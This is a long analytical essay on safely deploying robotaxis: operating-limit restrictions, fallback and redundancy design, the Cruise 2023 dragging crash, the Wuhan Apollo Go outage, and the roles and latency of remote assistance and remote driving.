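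An automatic trigger this sensitive is practical if it can restrict part of the service, for example by closing one ramp or road type to the cars, rather than shutting all of it every time. The team can then decide how much to restrict based on how well it understands the fault. Waymo's restriction of 6 November was too narrow, as the incursions three days later showed.

Operators also have reasons to retreat too little. Each pause costs revenue and embarrasses the company, and the people who judge whether a fix is good enough may have helped write it. A regulator doesn't have these interests. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, which is a good reason to stop relying on the company's own judgment.

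Regulators have their own weaknesses. They depend heavily on what operators report, and they have no power outside their jurisdiction. The DMV's order had no effect in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo made the decision itself. The order also took six days to become public.

A regulator that can only revoke an entire permit may hesitate to act. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost of a news article, says that rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 allowed it to impose a targeted restriction. The order prohibited freeway driving, including for driverless testing, but did not restrict driving on surface streets.

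Stopping part of the service should be easier than restarting it. The operator's safety staff, an automatic trigger or the regulator should each be able to stop it without the others' agreement, but restarting it should require someone outside the operator to accept the evidence. California now follows roughly this arrangement. The DMV, which has not given a timetable, will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo's pause in other states is voluntary, so the company can decide for itself when to end it.

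An operator can also retreat more easily when the previous stage still works. Waymo kept its surface-street service running, so giving up freeways meant longer journeys for some passengers rather than the end of the business. An operator that signs contracts or sets prices assuming it will keep using freeways will find it much harder to stop.

### Flooded streets

Waymo had also narrowed its operating limits a few weeks before the May freeway pause. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

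That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA noted in its recall letter that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. In May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

Narrowing the limits took hours, while new software might have taken weeks. But this kind of limit works only if the operator can predict where the excluded condition will occur, and water can rise on a street that no forecast or map has marked. Pausing service across a whole city is cruder, but it doesn't depend on predicting which streets will flood. When an operator can't tell whether its cars are within their operating limits, it should assume they aren't.

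The San Antonio car detected the water but responded to it wrongly, so a test of flood detection alone would have missed the fault. Exit criteria for a stage need to cover how the car responds to a hazard as well as whether it detects one.

### Taking the monitor out of the car

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin carried passengers with a safety monitor still in the car. This is a reasonable early stage because the company can learn about pick-ups, routes and passengers while someone is there to prevent the worst errors.

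Adding freeways changed where Waymo's cars drove, and the company could reverse the change by sending them back to surface streets. Removing a monitor affects every mile a car drives, including those on familiar roads. Removal should therefore start with a few cars, without public passengers, on the streets where monitors have had the least to do.

Without Tesla's mileage figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company has met a sensible condition for taking that step. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, one day after the car's launch in Austin. One day of service is too little to reveal a failure rate, so the argument for such a launch has to rest on records from earlier stages.

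A company that removes the monitors from its cars should keep enough trained staff, and enough cars with room for them, to bring the monitors back. Otherwise it can tighten its limits again only by stopping the service, which managers will be slower to order.

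## Deciding what the system does when it cannot continue

Narrowing the operating limits keeps cars away from conditions they can't handle, but it doesn't help a car that loses a sensor halfway across a junction. That car needs a fallback that works within seconds, usually before anyone can help. Cars seldom use their fallback, so even millions of miles of ordinary driving test it very little.

### From fault to recovery

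The car first has to detect that something is wrong. Broken parts are fairly easy to catch, because a dead camera stops sending images and a crashed computer fails to send its regular check-in signal. It is much harder to detect that the software has misunderstood a situation when every part is working. For that, engineers rely on indirect signs, such as two kinds of sensor disagreeing or the car not moving as its computer commanded.

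A very sensitive detector also raises false alarms. If it raises one every 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week will make 400 needless stops a week, some of them in bad places.

The car then has to choose a response.

| Response | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The fault barely affects driving, or a safe stopping place is close | A second fault leaves the car with no way to stop safely |
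| Slow down | The car can still perceive the road, but less far ahead | Faster traffic hits it from behind |
| Pull over | The car can steer and can tell that the way to the roadside is clear | It drives into something it hasn't detected |
| Stop in the lane | The car can't tell whether any other path is clear | It blocks traffic or an ambulance, or another vehicle hits it |

Pulling over can be risky even though it gets the car out of traffic, because the car has to drive through space it may no longer perceive correctly.

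Next, the car has to carry out the response with whatever still works. The main computer can't plan a stop once it has failed. Before any failure, it can keep planning a safe stop as it drives and store the latest plan on a backup computer, which can follow it for a few seconds. The plan soon goes out of date as other vehicles move, so a backup that has to drive for longer also needs working sensors.

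After the car stops, someone has to help the passengers, move the car, save its data and decide whether it can drive again. Operators should measure how long this recovery takes, as well as how long the car takes to stop. If 100 cars stop at once and ten crews each need half an hour per car, clearing the roads takes five hours.

### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep working

Some machines are safe as soon as they stop. A factory robot, for example, can cut its power and lock its joints. Engineers call such a system fail-safe, and it mainly needs a dependable way to detect faults and a separate way to stop. Ideally, it stops by default when everything else fails. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the brakes come on if a hose bursts.

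Other systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep working after a fault. These fail-operational systems need a second channel, meaning a complete set of parts that can do the job alone for as long as necessary. They also need a way to tell which channel is wrong when the two disagree. Each channel can check itself, or engineers can add a third and use the majority result.

On a quiet street, a driverless car that cannot continue its trip can often just brake. In the middle lane of a freeway, it may have to steer for half a minute to reach the shoulder, and on an elevated road with no shoulder, it has to reach an exit. If the exit is a mile away and the car drives at 40 miles an hour, its backup system has to work for 90 seconds. A company that wants to start using its cars on such roads may therefore need to add hardware.

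### Why backups disappoint

Suppose a car's steering has two channels. Let λ be the chance that a given channel fails in a given hour, and β the share of failures whose cause disables both channels. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then about

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

If each steering channel fails once in 10,000 hours and 1% of those failures have a cause that disables both channels, a total loss of steering is about 100 times as common as it would be if the channels failed independently. This is the same effect as in the earlier example of a main computer and its backup. Across 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a total loss of steering would happen once every 100 days instead of once in 27 years.

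The table shows what various improvements would achieve. It assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

| Number of channels | Each fails once in | Shared causes | All fail together about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 hours | None | 100 million hours |
| 2 | 10,000 hours | 1% | 1 million hours |
| 3 | 10,000 hours | 1% | 1 million hours |
| 2 | 100,000 hours | 1% | 10 million hours |
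| 2 | 10,000 hours | 0.1% | 9 million hours |

Adding a third channel hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Removing nine tenths of the shared causes helps nearly as much as making every part ten times more reliable, and may be much cheaper if it only requires a second power supply.

Shared causes of failure matter even more when the backup has to work only briefly. A backup that fails once in 10,000 hours has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of failing during a 90-second drive to an exit. But if 1% of main-channel failures also disable the backup, the car has a 1 in 100 chance of having no backup when the main channel fails.

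Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, because the car isn't using them. If mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours, a broken one goes unnoticed for an average of 500 hours, and the car spends about 5% of its time without a working backup. This means the main channel will fail while the backup is broken about once every 200,000 hours. Testing the backup before every ten-hour shift makes this about 100 times rarer.

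The 1% figure is only an assumption and is hard to verify. By the rule of three, an operator would have to see about 300 failures of the main channel, all with the backup still working, to show that the share is below 1%. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours of driving. It is more practical to list everything both channels depend on, including power, cooling, maps, software updates and the mechanic who services them. The list should also include assumptions about the world, because a fallback isn't independent of the driving software if both rely on the same mistaken picture of the road.

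### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A serious crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 illustrates this problem. It involved a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). A pedestrian had crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from the investigation that Cruise commissioned.

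| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, and afterwards recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, where immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
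| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts pulling over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The engineers who investigated found no failed hardware or software. The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. That classification depended on what the car had been tracking just before the impact, when it had largely lost the pedestrian, and its own body partly hid her from its laser sensors. So the mistake that contributed to the crash also led to the wrong fallback response. An error in the car's map also contributed to the second movement.

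A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel, which did not require identifying what was underneath. Without that signal, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A fallback should include a few crude checks like this, which still work when the software interprets the scene incorrectly.

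Nobody was watching the car continuously, and the remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected when it was already pulling over. It had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so no person could have assessed the situation before it moved again. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the remote staff's approval to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

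Waiting would have done little harm on a street with a 25-mile-an-hour limit. On a freeway, a stationary car might cause another crash, so the rule needs more thought there. But a car that may have hit a person, and can't tell where that person is, should normally stay still.

### What Cruise told regulators

The people who needed to know about the dragging learned of it slowly. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the company's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from other data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45.

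According to notes from later interviews, one remote operator saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Neither account shows that the operators realised she was being dragged, so they are weak evidence for Koopman's claim that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Whether or not the staff knew, the crisis team should have spoken to them that night.

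More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. The staff giving the briefings planned to play the full video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and the staff still didn't mention the dragging. The company also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even though senior communications staff knew by then that it had moved again.

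Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. A Cruise employee recalled offering to show the video to an analyst at the Public Utilities Commission, but the analyst said under oath that the employee had made no such offer. Smith (2024) also notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

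On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, given the cars' overall record. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and it was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But that record only measures how rarely the cars hit people. Cruise had one real case of what a car does after hitting someone, and in that case the fallback made the harm worse.

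California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and within days Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. It then recalled 950 driving systems for an update that would have kept the car still after this crash. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned. Smart Cities Dive reports that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. Cruise cut 24% of its staff in December 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

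Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That is a fair criticism of the briefings, but the car's design was also at fault. An operator should address both problems in advance by designing a fallback that can wait for a person and requiring the first report to a regulator to describe every movement the car made.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

When Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, failed in the Chinese city of Wuhan, cars stopped and stayed where they were. Police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) reports that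 some were on overpasses and elevated roads.

The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) spoke to a passenger whose car had stopped on the elevated Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and he said the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency help system responded.

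In a preliminary finding, police gave the cause as a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, but according to Wang, videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars. Baidu made no public statement about the cause, though an automated message in the passenger's car gave it as a "network issue" and customer service told another passenger much the same.

The more specific explanations are conjecture. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than had a fault in their driving software. An unnamed industry source suggested that a safety self-check had stopped them. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a cloud failure but cites only unspecified reports.

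Zhu's explanation fits the passenger's account, since the car later drove off the carriageway and so could evidently still drive. But the account is one person's memory of a stressful evening. Singh also reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan. If a central failure affected them all, either far more than 100 stopped or most weren't on the road. Nobody has published the figures that would settle this.

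Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the findings of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The fallback was inadequate, whatever caused the failure. Something shared by at least 100 cars failed, and many of them stopped in live lanes. A lost connection is a foreseeable fault, and a car that can still detect its surroundings and steer should respond by leaving the road at the next safe place. Extra computers in each car won't help if every car needs the same remote server to move.

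### The permit freeze and its end

China's national authorities responded by restricting the whole industry. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported on 29 April that they had suspended new robotaxi licences and called for a review. According to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para ‘robotaxis’ tras incidente en Wuhan*, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities.

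The freeze has since ended, at least in part. The review finished in late June and some cities began issuing permits again, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

In early July, Wuhan residents began posting videos of Apollo Go cars, some of which had safety drivers. By early August people could order rides in three districts, though FintecDaily reports that users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. The service had returned mainly to simpler roads on the outskirts. Restarting this way is sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether the new limits address the fault.

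A freeze can stop other fleets from growing while they have the same weakness, and it gives every company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But companies need to know what failed to check their own systems. Regulators may have told them privately. If not, the industry paused for three months without learning much from the failure that caused the pause.

FintecDaily also found that Apollo Go updated its rider terms on 18 August. The terms now list network faults, lost communications and power failures among the known risks riders accept when they order a car. This may affect who pays for the next failure, but it doesn't help stranded riders get off an elevated road.

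### When stopping is the problem

Wuhan was unusual mainly in its scale. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 11 reports of trouble with automated vehicles, some covering repeated incidents. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over in bad weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated stops in front of buses and trams, and the city's blackout in December 2025 caused many more.

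Tandon and colleagues argue that the minimal risk condition relies on designers' mistaken assumption that a car is less dangerous when it moves less. This is true only if everyone around the car can adapt to it being stationary, and an ambulance crew on a narrow street can't.

But not all of their examples support a case against stopping. In four of the 11, a car moved when it should have stayed still, including one that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. They also say a car that pinned a pedestrian caused more harm by stopping suddenly, but this appears to be the Cruise crash, in which the car stopped and then dragged her. The collection is also small, as Tandon and colleagues acknowledge, and companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. So it shows several ways a fallback can go wrong, but not how often each happens.

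They propose teaching cars to follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and other officials, giving them live data on roadworks, and making more use of remote help. They also want a central system for reporting incidents. In one test under controlled conditions, software recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 traffic officers a day would still misread about three of them. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the software to estimate its own confidence before it acts on an instruction.

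These abilities would help most when a working car meets an unfamiliar situation. A car with failed cameras or a dead computer can't read a gesture, so emergency crews need a simple way to move it themselves, without waiting for the company to answer the phone.

### A test list for the fallback

Because a fallback rarely runs, engineers have to trigger it on purpose to test it. If they simulate one kind of failure 300 times, across varied roads and traffic, and the fallback works every time, the rule of three lets them say with 95% confidence that it goes wrong less than 1% of the time for that kind of failure. Most of the trials can run in simulation, with enough on a test track to check that the simulator is accurate. The team should set the time limits and pass marks before testing, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the software.

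| Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Switch off the main computer at the highest permitted speed | The backup makes the safest stop that the road allows |
| Disable each part that both channels share, one at a time | The car can still brake and steer for as long as it needs to |
| Break the backup before a trip | The car detects the fault and doesn't set off |
| Put a dummy beneath a car that has just stopped after an impact | The car stays still until a person confirms that it is safe to move |
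| Cause a fault on a bridge, in a tunnel and on an elevated road | The car reaches an exit or shoulder, or the operator excludes that road |
| Cut the connection to one car, then to 100 at once | Cars that can still drive leave the traffic lanes without remote help |
| Send emergency calls from 100 cars at once | Every passenger reaches a person within the time limit |
| Stop a car in front of a fire engine | The crew can move it within the time limit without calling the company |
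| Show the car harmless oddities, such as steam or blowing litter | Needless stops stay below the agreed rate |
| Stage a serious crash at night | Safety staff have the full video, and regulators have an account of every movement, within the time limit |

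## Choosing what remote humans do

A self-driving car may need a person to guide it after it has stopped, or while it is still moving if it can't work out what to do. An operator can assign that person to remote assistance, remote driving or remote monitoring. These jobs differ mainly in who has to notice the problem and how long the car can safely wait for help.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | Remote monitoring |
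|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | Usually the vehicle, by asking | The vehicle, or a person who sees that it is stuck | The person watching |
| What the person sees | Camera views and detected objects for one situation | Live video for as long as the person drives | Continuous video or status data |
| What the person may command | A lane, a path, an answer or approval of a manoeuvre | Steering, braking and acceleration | Usually a stop |
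| What the vehicle may refuse | Advice it judges unsafe | Only what a collision-avoidance system overrides, if it has one | Ideally nothing, though it picks the stopping place |
| What should happen if the link drops | It waits, or makes a safe stop by itself | It makes a safe stop by itself at once | It stops, if its safety depends on the watcher |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says its remote assistance staff respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. They can suggest a path or lane, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo told a senator in a letter that advice usually takes seconds to arrive and that most of the time the car has resolved the question itself by then, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Aurora (2026),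 which runs driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving by what the vehicle does with a person's input. The person is assisting if the input goes to the software that interprets the scene or plans a path, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. Even someone turning a steering wheel is assisting if the car treats the movement as a hint about where to go.

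An assistant can still put a car in danger. If the assistant says a space is clear, the car may ignore an object it detected there. Shi and colleagues warn that a car sent outside its operating limits in this way can't reliably avoid a collision, so somebody has to watch it until it returns to those limits. An operator should list every answer that makes the car discount its sensors, and limit the car to a low speed after each one.

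Remote driving has an advantage when a vehicle needs help over a long distance. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, consider a driverless truck on a road where the lane markings have disappeared for several miles. A remote driver could take over while the truck was moving and drive it through the whole unmarked stretch. They argue that a remote assistant could help only after the truck had stopped, and then only with one problem at a time. But remote driving needs a much better network connection, so it may be unavailable on parts of the route.

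Their comparison is based on cases, not an experiment, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. They also overstate the need to stop. Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for advice, so a car that requests it early enough may not have to stop.

A remote monitor can read a vehicle's diagnostics and issue simple commands but can't drive it. Despite this limited control, monitoring is the most demanding of the three jobs because the person has to notice trouble without being prompted. If the safety case depends on that person, losing the connection is as serious as losing a sensor.

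### One request from start to finish

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a request for help at a stopped school bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The bus had stopped just before 8 a.m. to pick up children on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop in both directions. The sequence was as follows:

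1. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, stopped before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, on the Waymo's side of the road.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

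Nobody was hurt. It happened in daylight and clear weather, and the NTSB has not yet said why the assistant got the answer wrong. Latency probably wasn't the cause, because the car was standing still and the signals stayed on throughout. Seeing other cars drive past may have misled the assistant, but that is a guess.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so this one event doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people. But Koopman thinks their overall record around school buses is worse than that of human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he cites a rough calculation that they break the law there perhaps ten times as often. He doesn't show the calculation, so the figure is only a reason to ask Waymo how many stopped buses its cars encounter.

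### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

All seven companies that a US senator questioned in 2026 said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The claim is believable when the car has good information of its own. If a remote assistant tells it to drive through a wall, it can detect the wall and ignore the instruction.

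The Austin car requested help with the bus because it couldn't resolve the question itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A vehicle's ability to reject advice protects it least when the advice is about something it couldn't interpret. The car might still have braked for a child in the road, but traffic has to stop for a school bus partly because a child can run out from behind it, where the car's sensors can't detect them.

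At a school bus, a wrong "yes" delays the car by a minute or so, but a wrong "no" could kill a child, so the car should need stronger evidence to leave than to stay. It could wait until its own cameras show that the lights are off and the arms have folded, or require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets it move.

Suppose assistants wrongly clear a car once in 1,000 requests of this kind, and a fleet makes 10,000 of them a year. With one assistant per request, ten cars a year would drive past a bus illegally. If a second assistant also had to clear the car, and made entirely independent mistakes, this would happen about once a century. But if a poor camera image that misleads the first assistant also misleads the second one time in ten, it would happen about once a year. The second assistant therefore helps most when they have a different camera view and can't see the first assistant's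 answer.

Waymo had already recalled its cars over a different school-bus fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), software released in August 2025 sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on to get out of the way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

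The filing doesn't mention remote assistance, and the update couldn't have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer two months later. The car in January stayed stopped until it received an answer, so the update may have worked as intended. An operator that finds a fault in its software should check whether remote staff can cause the same dangerous behaviour, and fix both together.

The school district had asked Waymo to suspend its service while school buses were running. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA opened a review of the recall in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.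 That is encouraging, but undetected violations don't lead to citations. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

Remote assistance can also work well, particularly after a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. An assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Unlike the Cruise car in 2023, the Waymo did not move again until a person directed it.

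### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent seven American companies 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The latencies below are the time information takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the person.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way latency reported | Distance covered in that time at 30 mph |
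|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice | None | Unknown |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 1.3 to 1.9 m, 6.7 m at worst |
| Motional | Give guidance | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | 4.0 m and 1.1 m |
| Nuro | Give guidance | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | None | Unknown |
| Waymo | Give advice | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | 2.0 m and 3.4 m |
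| Zoox | Give guidance | 333 ms at worst | 4.5 m at worst |

Waymo has one exception to its rule against moving cars remotely. A specially trained team in the United States can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane. The company says the team has never done so outside training.

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that the figures could be misleading because its rate changes quickly as the technology improves and companies count sessions differently. This argument has some merit, since a company whose cars request help early and often may be more careful than one whose cars seldom do, and many requests are unnecessary.

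A company can publish how often its cars ask remote staff for help, and could avoid most of the confusion about that number by also publishing what it counts as a request. Without the number, outsiders can't estimate how much harm wrong answers might do. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and its remote staff get one answer in 1,000 wrong. If the cars ask for help every 100 miles, staff give 40 wrong answers a week. If the cars ask every 10,000 miles, staff give about one wrong answer every two and a half weeks.

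A buyer or regulator should therefore ask for four figures: requests per 1,000 miles, the share of requests in which the answer changed what the car did, the share of answers that were wrong, and the share of wrong answers that the car rejected. The company can measure the last figure by deliberately giving its cars wrong answers in simulation.

Markey especially criticised Waymo for employing half its remote assistants overseas, who hold foreign driving licences instead of American ones. Knowing local traffic law matters when helping a car respond to road signs and school buses. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States wouldn't have prevented the error. Testing assistants on the traffic rules of each city where the cars drive would address the problem more directly.

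In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman questions the companies' basic description of these jobs, pointing out that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person does some of it. The school-bus case supports his point, because SAE International counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and the car had prompted the assistant to do that. Whatever the job is called, a person whose answer can send a car past a school bus needs training and supervision suited to that responsibility.

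### Turning latency into distance

In 250 milliseconds, a car travels 3.4 metres at 30 miles an hour and 7.3 metres at 65. The table adds one second for the person to react and another 250 milliseconds for the command to get back to the car.

| Speed | Distance in 250 ms | Distance before the car responds to a remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 6.7 m |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 20 m |
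| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 44 m |

At freeway speed, the car would travel 44 metres before it started to brake. It would cover about two thirds of that distance while the human reacted, so a faster network could cut at most the remaining third. In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a simulator and found that their driving was already worse at a latency of about 300 milliseconds.

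A remote driver needs even the longest delays to be short, because one frozen picture at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Typical delays don't show how long the worst ones are. Waymo's delay figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its usual delay. The car should measure the delay itself and stop when the delay exceeds a fixed limit.

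Latency matters much less when a remote assistant is helping a stationary car, and the person's thinking time is the larger problem. A pedestrian walks about seven metres in five seconds, so a path that was clear when the assistant looked may be blocked by the time the answer arrives. The car has to check the path again before it moves, however fast the network is.

Markey said at a Senate hearing that Waymo's remote staff might have to step in within "a split second". Any car that needed help that quickly would be unfit for service without a driver, because a person takes time to react even over a perfect connection. Markey concedes in his report that no research or federal standard has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous. A legal limit on latency would be better suited to remote driving than to remote assistance.

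### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

Tesla has reported three crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* gives details from the company's filings.

| Date | Place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The car wouldn't move forward, so an operator took over, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
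| January 2026 | Austin | An operator took over after a request for help with navigation and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | An operator was recovering the car from a dead-end road and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both Austin crashes happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers in the car. When two people can control a car, each may assume the other is dealing with an obstacle, so the operator needs a rule about who brakes.

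These crashes also limit the claim about rejecting bad advice. A remote driver's commands go to the controls, and in all three cases the car carried them out until it hit something. A separate collision-avoidance system can override a remote driver, but it has to recognise fences and barricades when the car is moving at walking pace. It might also miss a stump hidden in grass, as the remote driver did.

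Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla doesn't publish how often its remote operators drive, so the three crashes could have come from 30 interventions or 30,000.

The speed limit kept the damage in the Houston crash minor, because a car at 10 miles an hour has a ninth of the energy it has at 30. But even a slow car can kill a pedestrian by running them over. Before driving a car out of a tight space, a remote operator needs to see the ground all around it, including the parts that its forward cameras miss.

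### Why people watch automation poorly

It is unrealistic to expect a person monitoring remotely to watch a system that nearly always works and notice when it doesn't. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice at the task but has to do it in the hardest cases.

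Bainbridge also observed that operators need time to understand a process well enough to control it. At industrial plants, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A remote driver who connects to a moving car has only seconds to do the same. Remote assistants can also lack situation awareness, so their screen should show what happened before the car requested help, perhaps by replaying the last ten seconds.

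She relied partly on wartime research by Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed targets. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved once a second around a blank dial. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half hour, and they had to report each one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour session.

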